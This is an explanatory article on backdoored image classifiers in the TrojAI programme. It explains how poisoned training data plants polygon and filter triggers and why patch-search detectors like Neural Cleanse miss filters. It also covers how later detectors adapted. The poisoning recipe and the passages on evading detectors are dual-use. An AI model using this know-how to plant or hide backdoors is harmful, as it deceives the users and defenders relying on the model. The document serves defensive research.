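# Polygon and filter triggers in the TrojAI image rounds: what each reveals about backdoor detection

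## Backdoored image classifiers and TrojAI's two kinds of trigger, 2020

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. An image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, can carry a backdoor and still sort ordinary pictures correctly, giving the attacker's chosen wrong answer only when the trigger is in the picture. TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence), a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, contracted research teams to build software that finds such backdoors in finished models. Its documents call a backdoor a "trojan". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, which began in 2020 with image classifiers.

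Those image tests used two kinds of trigger, a coloured polygon pasted into the picture and an Instagram-style filter that recolours the whole picture. The programme's later analysis found that detectors caught filter backdoors more easily than polygon ones. Filters had earlier seemed harder to detect because methods that search a model for a small patch tend to miss them.

### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

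The programme assumed that the user of a model got it from somebody else. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, points out that many organisations take models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. Such a user cannot clean the data and can only examine the model.

NIST's *TrojAI* (2019), the programme's public web page, gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier in a self-driving car. Suppose its training set holds thousands of photographs of stop signs and speed limit signs. An attacker pastes a yellow square onto some of the stop-sign photographs, changes their labels to "speed limit sign", and returns them to the training set. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels, so the network learns to classify stop signs with a yellow square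 as speed limit signs while still recognising plain stop signs. On the road, a yellow sticky note on a stop sign triggers the same error, and the car drives through. Here "stop sign" is the source class, the class whose pictures the attacker wants misread, and "speed limit sign" is the target class.

The network could also learn a cruder rule, that a yellow square on any sign means "speed limit sign". To prevent this, TrojAI's model builders often also pasted the trigger onto other signs and left those labels correct, according to Reese and colleagues. The network then has to learn that the trigger changes the label for only one source class. An attacker who wants the cruder rule relabels triggered pictures of every class.

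TrojAI's *Introduction* explains that a useful trigger has to be rare in normal use, because a common one would set off the backdoor during routine testing and alert the users. It also helps if the attacker can produce the trigger at will. A sticky note meets both conditions. A photo filter is rare enough in a car's camera feed, but an attacker would presumably need access to the camera or the image stream to apply it.

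Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, describe the tool that generates the poisoned data and trains the models. They count a backdoor as successfully planted when the model performs as its user expects on normal inputs and gives the attacker's label, at a rate the attacker sets, when the trigger is present. They tested the tool on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by relabelling triggered 4s as 5s and training 2,160 small networks. One trigger was a mark shaped like a reversed lambda. When its position was fixed, at least 11 of the 15 networks in every setting reached 95% accuracy on both clean and triggered digits. Adding more poisoned data does not guarantee a better backdoor, at least when the trigger's position varies. When the mark moved around the picture without rotating, 13 or 14 of 15 networks reached the same accuracy at a poisoning rate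 of 5%, but only 2 of 15 did at 50%.

### The detector's task and its two scores

A TrojAI detector receives one trained model and a few clean example pictures for each class. It returns the probability that the model is poisoned, meaning that the model carries a backdoor. It does not have to identify the trigger, the source class or the target class. Half the models in each of the first two rounds were poisoned, so a detector with no evidence about a model should return 0.5. NIST's *Submission* guide specifies the same value for any model a detector fails to score in time.

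NIST kept the test models sequestered so that teams couldn't solve the cases by hand, since the programme's goal was automatic detection. Teams submitted their software, and NIST ran it on a machine without a network connection and posted the score. According to *Round 3 is Now Live!* (Kulp-McDowall, 2020), Round 2 submissions had 24 hours for 144 models, or ten minutes per model. Because teams could resubmit and tune their software against the test score, NIST also held back a third set of models, the holdout set, to check for overfitting.

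The teams developed their detectors on a public training set of about a thousand models, each labelled clean or poisoned. A detector could therefore learn how poisoned models differ from clean ones without reconstructing any trigger.

NIST initially ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes a detector based on *p*, its stated probability that a model is poisoned. The penalty is −ln *p* for a poisoned model and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one. The score is the average penalty over all test models, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. An answer of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.105 if the model is poisoned and 2.303 if it is clean, so a few confident mistakes can greatly worsen a good average. Teams soon learned to clip their probabilities away from 0 and 1.

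The other main score, ROC-AUC, depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. NIST sweeps a decision threshold from 0 to 1, plots the share of poisoned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged, and takes the area under the curve. The area equals the chance that the detector rates a random poisoned model above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector can do well on ROC-AUC and poorly on cross-entropy. If it answers 0.51 for every poisoned model and 0.49 for every clean one, its ROC-AUC is a perfect 1, but its cross-entropy is 0.673, barely better than answering 0.5 for every model. Reese and colleagues report that teams put so much effort into calibrating their probabilities that the programme eventually made ROC-AUC its primary measure.

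Neither number shows how well a detector works in general. NIST warns on its *Results* page that leaderboard scores indicate performance only on the dataset tested. The warning is especially relevant here because all the models in a round came from one generating process.

### Round 1: polygons only

According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the program aims both to develop backdoor detectors and to investigate what makes detection hard. NIST therefore designed each round as an experiment, deliberately varying a few factors and recording many others.

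Round 1 of the programme, documented in NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, used only polygon triggers; filters came later. Each polygon had 3 to 12 sides and a single, randomly chosen colour, and sat on the surface of a traffic sign. The training set held 1,000 models of three architectures (ResNet50, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121), each of which sorted invented traffic signs into five classes with more than 99% accuracy. NIST composited the signs onto photographs of roads and varied the weather, viewing angle and position.

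The deliberately varied factors were the architecture, the size of the polygon and the poisoned fraction, which is the share of the target class's training pictures that were really triggered pictures of something else. Any of these might affect detection. For example, a bigger yellow square, or more stop signs relabelled as speed limit signs, could leave a stronger trace in the model. NIST plotted detectors' cross-entropy against each factor, found no clear pattern, and concluded that none of the three predicted how hard a backdoor was to detect. NIST judged this by eye, and only for plain polygons. Still, polygon size ranged from about 2% to 24% of the sign, so a strong effect of size should have been visible.

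The round was also fairly tractable. To complete it, a submission needed a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half that of always answering 0.5. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a notice dated 3 August, gives the holdout scores of the submissions that had met this threshold on the test set. The best reached 0.225, with an ROC-AUC of 0.97. Two teams missed the threshold on the holdout models, at 0.399 and 0.414, although each ranked a poisoned model above a clean one about 89% of the time. With 100 holdout models, the 95% margins on those two scores were about 0.12 either way, so both intervals included the threshold. A software bug also left two test models labeled as poisoned although they had no trigger.

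### Round 2: trigger type becomes a factor

The software for filter triggers already existed when Round 1 opened. In March 2020 Karra and colleagues listed four filters in their tool and credited Liu and colleagues (2019) with first showing that a change to the whole image could serve as a trigger. Filters entered the tests in Round 2, in August 2020. NIST's documentation for that round, *image-classification-aug2020*, lists trigger type as one of three designed factors, with two levels (polygon and "instagram filter"). By then the list of filters included a fifth.

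| | Round 1 (June 2020) | Round 2 (August 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Training / test / holdout models | 1,000 / 100 / 100 | 1,104 / 144 / 144 |
| Classes per model | 5 | 5 to 25 |
| Architectures | 3 | more than 20 |
| Triggers | polygons | polygons and five filters |
| Polygon size | about 2–10% or 16–24% of the sign | 2–25% of image area |
| Poisoned fraction | about 5–15% or 45–55% | 1–50% |
| Designed factors | architecture, polygon size, poisoned fraction | number of classes, trigger type, number of classes attacked |

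The number of source classes also varied now, with the trigger working on one class in some models, two in others, and every class in the rest. In the running example, the narrowest attack makes the model misclassify only stop signs as speed limit signs, while the broadest makes it classify any sign with the yellow square, or any picture with the right filter, as a speed limit sign.

More classes and many more architectures arrived at the same time as filters, so a difference in scores between rounds is little evidence about filters. Comparing polygon and filter models within the same round is more informative, but the samples are small. Half of the 144 test models, or 72, were poisoned. An even split between trigger types would leave about 36 with filters, or roughly seven per filter. That might be enough to reveal a large gap between polygons and filters, but hardly enough to rank the filters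 among themselves. The round closed at the end of October 2020 amid concerns over false positives, and Round 3 repeated its design with adversarial training added.

### What each trigger does to the pixels

To insert a polygon trigger, TrojAI's code uses a mask that marks the polygon's pixels. It replaces those pixels with the polygon's colour, which is the same for every photograph, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

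NIST may have measured the Round 2 polygons, listed at 2% to 25%, as a share of the sign's area, as in Round 1, since a polygon covering a quarter of the image would not fit on the smallest signs, which covered only a fifth of it. On that reading, the smallest polygons covered about 200 of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. If the percentages refer to the whole image, the polygons covered about 1,000 to 12,500 pixels, so the larger ones were not small.

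A filter computes each pixel's new value from the old one, without using a mask. Kelvin is the simplest example, because one of its steps lays an orange sheet over the entire picture at 20% opacity. Every pixel keeps 80% of its own colour and takes 20% of the orange, which has RGB values of (255, 153, 0). A stop-sign red of (200, 30, 30) becomes (211, 55, 24), and a sky blue of (120, 170, 220) becomes (147, 167, 176). The red channel rises by 11 in the first pixel and by 27 in the second. *TAD* (2021), a paper on a black-box backdoor detector, describes filter triggers as changing the colour value of every pixel. That is very nearly right, though this step would leave a pixel unchanged if it already had exactly that orange.

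Each of the other filters has its own set of operations, defined in TrojAI's filter code. None of the five filters adds a border or a blur. Two, Lomo and Toaster, add a vignette, a gradual change of shade between the centre of the picture and its edges.

| Filter | Main steps | What the new pixel value depends on, besides the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Gotham | removes most of the colour, mixes in dark blue, raises contrast | nothing else |
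| Nashville | tints dark areas navy and light areas cream, raises contrast and saturation | average brightness of the picture |
| Kelvin | brightens, halves the saturation, adds the orange sheet | average brightness of the picture |
| Lomo | shifts the levels of red and green, darkens towards the edges | position in the picture |
| Toaster | tints dark areas deep red, brightens, raises contrast, adds two coloured vignettes | position in the picture |

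Gotham is thus a pure recolouring that always turns a given colour into the same new colour, wherever the pixel is. Nashville and Kelvin also correct the picture's overall brightness, Kelvin as its first step and Nashville as its last, so the same red can come out differently in a dark photograph and a bright one. With Lomo and Toaster, the result depends on the pixel's distance from the centre. All five filters preserve the outlines of objects, and a person would normally still recognise a filtered stop sign.

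For each polygon model, NIST released an image file of the trigger, which anyone can paste onto a sign to set off the backdoor. Filter models have no such file because no single image would work as the trigger on every photograph. Many detection methods, including the well-known Neural Cleanse, look for a compact patch that changes a model's answer. Reese and colleagues single out filter triggers for challenging the assumption that a trigger is such a patch.

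## Why a search for a small patch misses a filter

*Neural Cleanse* (2019) uses trigger inversion, an optimization search for an input change that would act as a trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues designed it for a user who has a finished model and some correctly labelled clean pictures but doesn't know what the trigger looks like. They assumed that an attacker would keep the trigger small to avoid notice, and many later inversion methods adopted both this assumption and their formula for applying a trigger to a picture. A filter defeats the method in two separate ways. The formula cannot describe what most filters do to a pixel, and the final test flags a backdoor when the change is unusually small, whereas a filter changes the whole picture.

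### The search and the outlier test

Neural Cleanse takes each class in turn and supposes that it is the target. It then searches for a single change that pushes clean pictures of all the other classes into that class. The change has two unknowns. The mask *m* gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly to overwrite the pixel. The pattern *d* gives each pixel a colour to overwrite it with. A pixel with the old value *x* gets the new value

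x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d

in each of its three colour channels. At *m* = 0 the pixel keeps its colour, and at *m* = 1 the pattern replaces it completely. All three channels share the same *m*, and one mask and one pattern have to serve for every picture.

For a supposed target class *t* and a network *f*, the search minimizes

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean pictures. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, −ln of the probability that the network gives to class *t*, so it is small when the altered pictures land in that class. The second term penalizes large masks. |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values over all pixels: 1,500 pixels fully overwritten count as 1,500, and so do 3,000 pixels half overwritten. The weight λ sets the price per pixel. The program adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures still end up in class *t*.

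Even in a clean model, every class has some mask that will send any picture to it. For example, any competent classifier will answer "speed limit sign" if a picture of that sign covers the whole frame. A backdoor lets a smaller mask work for one class. If a polygon of 1,500 pixels sends every picture to the target class, the search needs a mask of no more than about 1,500 pixels for that class, while the masks for other classes must be large enough to override the real content of the pictures.

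The last step compares the mask norms of all the classes. Neural Cleanse takes their median, then each norm's distance from the median, then the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class is

|its norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the norms are normally distributed, so an index of 2 means roughly two standard deviations. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, with triggers covering about 1% to 7% of the picture. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2.

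### What the formula can do to a pixel

At a given pixel position, the old value *x* varies from picture to picture, but *m* and *d* stay fixed, so the new value is a straight-line function of *x* with slope 1 − *m*. This slope lies between 0 and 1, so two old values that differ by 100 can differ by at most 100 afterwards.

Raising contrast requires a line with a slope greater than 1. A filter might turn a red value of 100 into 80 and a red value of 200 into 220, which stretches a difference of 100 to 140. No choice of *m* and *d* does this. Setting *m* to 1 everywhere and using the filtered photograph as the pattern would work for a single photograph, but the same mask and pattern would replace every other picture with that photograph.

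The formula also treats each colour channel separately, so a pixel's new red value cannot depend on its old green or blue values, as it must when a filter removes colour. Suppose a filter turns pictures grey by averaging the three channels. It changes the red value of a stop-sign red pixel (200, 30, 30) to 87 but leaves that of a light grey pixel (200, 200, 200) at 200. Both pixels start with the same red value, so the formula must give them the same new red value.

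Some filter steps fit the formula. Kelvin's orange sheet can be written with *m* = 0.2 at every pixel and the orange as *d*. Darkening towards the edges can be written with a black pattern and a mask that grows stronger away from the centre. But every TrojAI filter except Lomo has at least one step that does not fit: a rise in contrast, a loss of colour, or a correction for the picture's average brightness, which a fixed mask and pattern cannot take into account.

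The search could still succeed, because it only has to find some mask and pattern that set off the backdoor, not copy the filter. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tried the recovered triggers on pictures that the search had not used. The recovered trigger for a patch backdoor sent 92% of pictures to the target class. For backdoors using the filters 1977, Kelvin and Moon, the recovered triggers did so for 64%, 67% and 74% of pictures. The attacker's original triggers worked more than 95% of the time.

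The same experiment included another backdoor, whose trigger blends a fixed pattern into the picture, which is the operation the formula describes. The recovered trigger worked on 91% of pictures, so the drop for filters seems to come from the kind of change they make to a pixel. The success rate of two thirds for filters suggests that the formula captures part of a filter, perhaps its overall tint, and misses the rest. The comparison covers one architecture, and it measures how well recovered triggers work, not how often Neural Cleanse detects a backdoor.

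### A whole-picture mask in a test for small ones

Even a perfect imitation of a filter would not stand out in the outlier test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier has ten classes, and that the searches for its nine clean classes return masks with norms of 8,600, 9,000, 9,400, 9,800, 10,000, 10,200, 10,600, 11,000 and 11,400. The tenth class is the target of a backdoor. If the trigger is a polygon, the search finds a mask with a norm of 1,500, but if it is a filter, the best imitation has to spread over the picture and has a norm of 9,200.

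| Trigger | Target's mask norm | Median of all ten | MAD | Target's index | Highest index among clean classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 1,500 | 9,900 | 800 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| Filter | 9,200 | 9,900 | 700 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

With the polygon, the target class's mask size is 8,400 below the median, which gives an anomaly index of 8,400 / (1.4826 × 800), or about 7.1. With the filter, it is only 700 below the median, and the index is about 0.7. Two clean classes have even smaller masks. No class has an index above 2, so Neural Cleanse labels the model clean.

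The invented polygon has a realistic size. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a paper on false alarms in backdoor detection, reports that the polygons in Round 2's training models covered 85 to 3,200 pixels, so NIST's 2% to 25% cannot refer to the whole picture. For a real filter, Kelvin's orange sheet has a mask of 0.2 everywhere, which gives a norm of about 10,035 on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The formula reproduces the orange sheet exactly, but the mask's index would be close to zero among the nine clean classes above.

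Large patches cause the same problem. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted white squares of increasing size in a traffic-sign classifier that takes 32 by 32 pixel pictures. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14, about 19% of the picture, its mask was as large as those of the clean classes and the index fell below 2. The limit depends on how large a mask the clean classes need. In a face recognition model with 1,283 people, the method still caught triggers covering 39% of the picture. It did much worse on CIFAR-10, where Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) found in *ABS* that Neural Cleanse caught every trigger covering up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those covering 6%, and none that were larger.

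Allowing larger masks doesn't solve the problem, because large masks also work on clean models. When Liu, Shen and colleagues let another patch-search program return triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it found a working trigger in more than 400 of Round 2's 552 clean training models. A size limit reduces these false alarms but also excludes filters.

Reese and colleagues' "localization assumption" covers only this size problem. A method could drop every requirement that the trigger be compact, but if it kept the mask-and-pattern formula, it still could not raise contrast or remove colour.

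### Measured detection rates

Liu, Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of Neural Cleanse on filters, comparing it with their own detector. For each of seven combinations of dataset and architecture, they trained three models backdoored with a Nashville filter and three with a Gotham filter, 42 in total. They ran Neural Cleanse five times on every model and averaged the results, counting a success when the classes it flagged included the true target.

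With the full training set, Neural Cleanse detected between 17% and 33% of the filter models, depending on the combination, and between 60% and 78% of the models with patches or fixed perturbations as triggers. With only one clean picture per class, it detected 17% of the filter models in every combination, and its rate on the other models fell to between 7% and 33%. The one-picture results are poor evidence about filters, since the method detected few models with any kind of trigger. TrojAI's Round 2 provided 10 to 20 clean pictures per class, which puts it between these two settings.

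Neural Cleanse succeeded on 17% of the models, about one in six, and some of those successes may be luck. A method that sometimes flags a clean class will sometimes flag the target class by accident, and the comparison doesn't give a false-alarm rate for Neural Cleanse.

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) tested TABOR and K-arm, two descendants of Neural Cleanse that also search for a mask and a pattern, but not Neural Cleanse itself. The models all had the same architecture and were trained on CIFAR-10, and the detectors had ten clean images per class. Both methods detected all 20 models whose trigger was a small yellow patch. Of the 20 models whose trigger was a Nashville filter, TABOR detected 5 and K-arm detected none. TABOR also flagged 3 of the 20 clean models, so its detection rate on the filter models was barely distinguishable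 from its false alarm rate.

| Detector and data | Patch or other pixel triggers detected | Filter triggers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, full training set (Liu, Lee and colleagues) | 60–78% | 17–33% |
| Neural Cleanse, one picture per class (Liu, Lee and colleagues) | 7–33% | 17% |
| TABOR, ten pictures per class (Wang, Mei and colleagues) | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| K-arm, ten pictures per class (Wang, Mei and colleagues) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

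In both experiments the backdoors worked on pictures of any class, the case Neural Cleanse was built for. The type of trigger is therefore the most likely reason for the gap, although the experiments used only two filters, and only Nashville appears in both.

### Single source classes and other reasons to fail

The TrojAI rounds do not isolate the trigger type in this way. In Round 2, many backdoors worked on only one or two source classes, which breaks Neural Cleanse whatever the trigger. Suppose a yellow polygon turns stop signs, and only stop signs, into speed limit signs. When Neural Cleanse tests the speed limit class, it searches for a single change that moves images from all the other classes into it. The polygon works only on stop signs, often because the model builders trained the network to ignore it on other classes. The mask therefore has to grow until it changes the prediction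 for those classes too, and by then it may be as large as a clean class's mask.

Wang, Yao and colleagues foresaw this case and proposed running a separate search for every pair of source and target classes, then looking for an unusually small mask among the pairs. This worked on a digit classifier in which they had backdoored one pair. But a Round 2 model with 25 classes has 600 such pairs. At 14.6 seconds per search, their measured average on a fairly small face recognition network, 600 searches would take almost two and a half hours, and a Round 2 submission had about ten minutes per model. They suggested that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the computation but left the details to later work.

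Searching each class pair separately can find a single-source polygon. It does not help with a single-source filter, because each search would still use the same formula and the comparison would still favour small masks. A search for a small patch also misses a filter that works on every class, even though that filter meets the assumption that one trigger works for all classes. A filter model in Round 2 could be missed because its trigger is a filter, because the trigger is single-source, or both, so a low score there would not by itself show that filters were the cause.

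Network depth is another confounder. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, planted small, simple patches in four large architectures on each of two datasets. In seven of the eight combinations, Neural Cleanse classified the clean model and its backdoored counterpart the same way. They tested only one pair of models per combination, but the architectures included ResNet101, and Round 2 used networks as deep as ResNet152. They also proved that the method can never flag a model with two classes, because both norms lie equally far from their median and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. TrojAI's models had at least five classes, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

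Neural Cleanse did badly on Round 2 even without the filter models, which Liu, Shen and colleagues left out of their test on the grounds that the method does not handle them. It detected the backdoor in 180 of the 252 polygon models, but it also flagged 332 of the 552 clean models. The researchers attribute such false alarms largely to natural triggers, which are small changes that flip a model's output although nobody planted them.

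### When Neural Cleanse flags a filter model anyway

The outlier test does not check whether the recovered trigger resembles the planted one, so it will flag a filter model if some small patch happens to set off the same backdoor. For example, a network that has learned to link an orange tint with "speed limit sign" might also respond to a small patch of intense orange. In the ten-class example, any mask below about 7,500 would push the target's index above 2, and Neural Cleanse would then identify the right class but recover a patch instead of the filter.

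Such substitutes exist for patch backdoors. Wang, Yao and colleagues examined two face recognition models whose triggers, a square and a watermark, covered about 3,500 pixels each. The search returned masks with norms of only 311 and 574. They differed from the real triggers in position and appearance, yet triggered the backdoor at least 97.5% of the time. An attacker had made both models by tuning the trigger to particular neurons inside the network, which the researchers think lets a wider range of inputs set off the backdoor.

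TrojAI planted its image backdoors through poisoned training data instead. In the four models that Wang, Yao and colleagues poisoned this way, the recovered patches appeared where the planted ones had been, and in three of the four they were nearly as large. In the fourth, the recovered mask measured 171 and the planted trigger 576. That model was the only one to use images of 224 by 224 pixels, the size in TrojAI's example. Poisoned data can therefore produce small substitutes too, at least for patches. Neural Cleanse detected 17% to 33% of filter triggers with a full training set, so a small patch may occasionally substitute for a filter, but not reliably.

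## How detectors were adapted to filters, 2019 to 2023

Trigger inversion can use any family of image changes whose settings a program can adjust step by step until the model answers with the supposed target class, not just a mask and pattern. From 2019, researchers replaced the patch with a transform of the whole image, and in 2021 another group examined the model's weights instead of searching for a trigger. Both approaches detected filter backdoors. Their scores date from that period, and the current assessment is in the programme's 2026 final report.

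### A filter can take fewer numbers than a patch

The simplest kind of recolouring computes a pixel's new red value as a weighted sum of its old red, green and blue values, plus a constant:

r′ = a₁r + a₂g + a₃b + a₄

It does the same for green and blue, with their own weights and constants. The nine weights form a 3×3 matrix and the three constants form an offset, for a total of 12 numbers shared by every pixel of every picture. A mask and pattern for a 224 by 224 pixel picture have 50,176 mask values and 150,528 colour values, or 200,704 numbers in all.

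The 12 numbers can express the steps that the patch formula cannot. Setting all nine weights to 1/3 turns a picture grey. A weight of 1.4 on each channel's own value, with a constant of −60, raises contrast by turning 100 into 80 and 200 into 220. TrojAI's filters include brightness corrections and vignettes, so 12 numbers would only approximate them, but an approximation may be enough to set off the backdoor.

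A detector has to limit the search so that the altered pictures stay recognisable, much as Neural Cleanse has to keep its masks small. If all nine weights are zero, every picture becomes the same blank colour, and even a clean model assigns them all to the same class.

### ABS: find a suspect neuron, then a filter that excites it

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) already searched for filter triggers before TrojAI's first round opened. Liu, Lee and colleagues assumed that a backdoor depends heavily on at least one neuron. ABS runs the model on a clean picture and records every neuron's activation (its output value). It then varies one neuron's activation, holds the rest of that layer at the recorded values, and tracks how the scores of all the classes change. In the researchers' example, a neuron has an activation of 20 for an ordinary picture of an aeroplane, and raising it to about 70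 makes the model classify the picture as a car.

Ordinary neurons can also raise a class's score, so ABS applies two checks to the candidates. For each neuron and class, it takes the smallest rise across the clean pictures, because a planted trigger should work on all of them. For each neuron, it then subtracts the second-largest of these rises from the largest, because a neuron for a common feature tends to raise the scores of several classes. The ten neurons with the largest differences go on to the next step.

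For each of these neurons, ABS searches for a picture change that raises the neuron's activation while changing its neighbours' activations as little as possible. To find a filter, it stacks the picture with three processed copies, which hold the maximum, minimum and average values around each pixel, and multiplies the stack by a set of numbers that the search must find. This resembles the colour matrix with extra inputs. A visual similarity term keeps the result close to the original picture.

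On models with Nashville or Gotham backdoors, the transforms ABS recovered sent 90% to 100% of clean pictures to the target class, depending on the dataset and architecture. Liu, Lee and colleagues compare these success rates with Neural Cleanse's 17% to 33%, but that figure is the share of models Neural Cleanse caught, so the two aren't directly comparable. ABS also found "triggers" in clean models, and the best of these worked on 20% to 80% of pictures, depending on the dataset and architecture. Where the maximum was 80%, it was close to the rates for backdoored models, though few clean models came near it.

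ABS did less well in a later test by other researchers, Wang, Mei and colleagues. It caught 13 of their 20 filter models, with no false alarms on 20 clean ones. K-arm, the patch search, caught none of the filter models.

ABS was also slow on large networks, taking 82 minutes for a VGG16 network with 224 by 224 images, while Round 2 allowed about ten minutes per model. According to Liu and colleagues' code page, they entered an enhanced version in Rounds 1 to 4. Among other changes, this version directly raised the target class's score as well as increasing the suspect neuron's activation.

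### TAD: try the filters on the list

TrojAI had published its five filters, so a detector could try each one. *TAD* describes a detector that does this in its second stage, after checking for polygons. It only needs to run images through the model and read the outputs.

The polygon stage pastes plain squares at the centre of the clean pictures, in nine sizes and a few randomly chosen colours. It flags the model if enough of the squares change its answer with very high confidence. Plain squares work because only the trigger's size had to be right in the researchers' trials. Moving a trigger made no difference, changing its shape made little, and a single random colour exposed a poisoned model about 54% of the time.

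A model that passes goes to the filter stage. The detector applies each of the five filters to the clean pictures of every class and looks for a filter that changes the model's answer for all the pictures in a class. It requires all of them to change because a filter also changes some answers in clean models.

The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.91 on the Round 3 test models. It took an average of 7.1 minutes per model, or about 34 hours for all 288, just within NIST's 36-hour limit. The paper also reports a "ROC-AUC" for each group of holdout models, which cannot be right for a group that contains only poisoned models. The reported numbers match the fraction of models classified correctly: 64 of 72 polygon models, 66 of 72 filter models and 127 of 144 clean ones. Filters were thus no harder than polygons for this detector, although it was given the possible filters in advance but not the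 polygons. It might have missed a filter outside that set.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, raised the ROC-AUC to 0.93 with a refined version that still started from the known list. They kept the polygon stage first because a polygon sometimes sets off a filter backdoor, but they never saw a filter set off a polygon backdoor. This means a small polygon can substitute for a filter in some of TrojAI's models. The order affects only which type of trigger the detector reports, since a flag from either stage marks the model as poisoned.

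### FeatureRE and UNICORN: search without a list

FeatureRE, which Wang, Mei and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not assume any knowledge of what the trigger looks like. A filter changes pixels differently in every picture, but a backdoored network has learned to give all those pictures the same wrong answer. The researchers observed that the triggered pictures also produce nearly the same values on a small group of internal neurons, whatever else the pictures show, so they constrained those values when searching for the trigger.

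FeatureRE splits the network in two. The first part, *A*, turns a picture *x* into internal features *a*, and the second part, *B*, turns the features into an answer. For a supposed target class *t*, the search minimizes

ℓ(t, B((1 − m)·a + m·d)).

This is Neural Cleanse's formula with features in place of pixels. The mask *m* selects neurons, and *d* holds the values to write into them. To tie those values to an actual picture change, FeatureRE trains a second neural network, *F*, to alter pictures, and sets *d* to the average features of the altered pictures. FeatureRE requires each altered picture to stay close to the original and the selected features to vary little between altered pictures, and it limits the mask to about 5% of the features. It calls the model backdoored if the resulting trigger works on more than 80% of pictures.

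FeatureRE caught 18 of the 20 filter models on which ABS had performed poorly and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. On patch backdoors it caught all 20, also with one false alarm. An attacker who knows the method can weaken it by training patch backdoors to mix their features with ordinary ones. When the researchers tested this, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, although the models also lost about seven points of accuracy on clean images.

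UNICORN (2023) instead keeps the patch and looks for a space in which the trigger is one. Reese and colleagues describe it as optimizing a mask, a pattern and a transformation at the same time. If φ is the transformation into the new space, the altered picture is

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·d).

When φ leaves the picture unchanged, this reduces to the Neural Cleanse formula. The loss again favors triggers that produce the target class, with an added constraint that separates the neurons the backdoor uses from the rest. UNICORN's recovered triggers worked on an average of 95.6% of pictures across eight kinds of attack. Three of those attacks were the filters on which Neural Cleanse's triggers had worked 64% to 74% of the time. If the average weights the attacks equally, UNICORN must have averaged at least 88% on the three filters, even if it scored 100% on the other five. These figures are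 not detection rates, which also depend on how often the search succeeds on a clean model.

### The cost of a freer search: natural triggers

Every extra freedom gives the search more ways to flip a clean model's predictions. FeatureRE's developers varied the limit on how far the altered picture could stray from the original, using backdoors whose trigger differs from picture to picture. At the tightest limit, FeatureRE caught 18 of 20 poisoned models and flagged no clean ones. At the loosest, it caught all 20 but also flagged 3 of 20 clean models.

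Such false alarms often come from patterns the model has actually learned. In one clean CIFAR-10 network, ABS recovered a pattern resembling antlers that made the network classify other pictures as "deer". Most deer photographs in that dataset show antlers, so the network had learned to rely on them. An attacker could use this natural trigger much as they would use a planted one. In TrojAI, flagging a clean model because of such a trigger would still count as a false alarm, because the programme scored detectors on whether somebody had poisoned the model.

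Natural triggers were common in Round 2, and Kulp-McDowall gave false positives and the progress so far as the two reasons for moving straight to Round 3. Round 3 added adversarial training, in which the model builders make small changes to some training images, chosen to cause errors, and train the network to classify those images correctly anyway. This should make natural triggers less likely to change the network's output, while the poisoned data still trains it to respond to the planted trigger.

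NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the documentation for Round 3, lists two methods of adversarial training. The model builders attacked 10% or 30% of the training batches, at strengths of 4, 8 or 16 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale. Filters can change colours much more than this; the orange layer of the Kelvin filter alone lowers the blue value of a sky-blue pixel by 44 steps. The training therefore gave no direct protection against natural filters or strongly coloured natural patches, though it may have helped indirectly. *TAD*'s detector still flagged 17 of the 144 clean holdout models in Round 3, about half at the polygon stage and half at the filter stage. Its developers could not distinguish these models' responses from those of poisoned models.

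Ex-Ray, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, is designed to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones after another detector has found a trigger. Suppose the detector has found a change that makes the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest group of internal neurons that accounts for the ordinary difference between the two classes. When the model processes a stop sign, replacing those neurons' values with their values for a speed limit sign should change the classification to "speed limit sign", and the reverse replacement should change it to "stop sign". Ex-Ray then repeats the procedure with plain stop signs and stop signs that carry the suspected trigger. If the two groups of neurons overlap heavily, the trigger resembles the features of a speed limit sign, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. If they differ, the trigger works through something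 other than the features that normally distinguish the classes, which suggests that somebody planted it.

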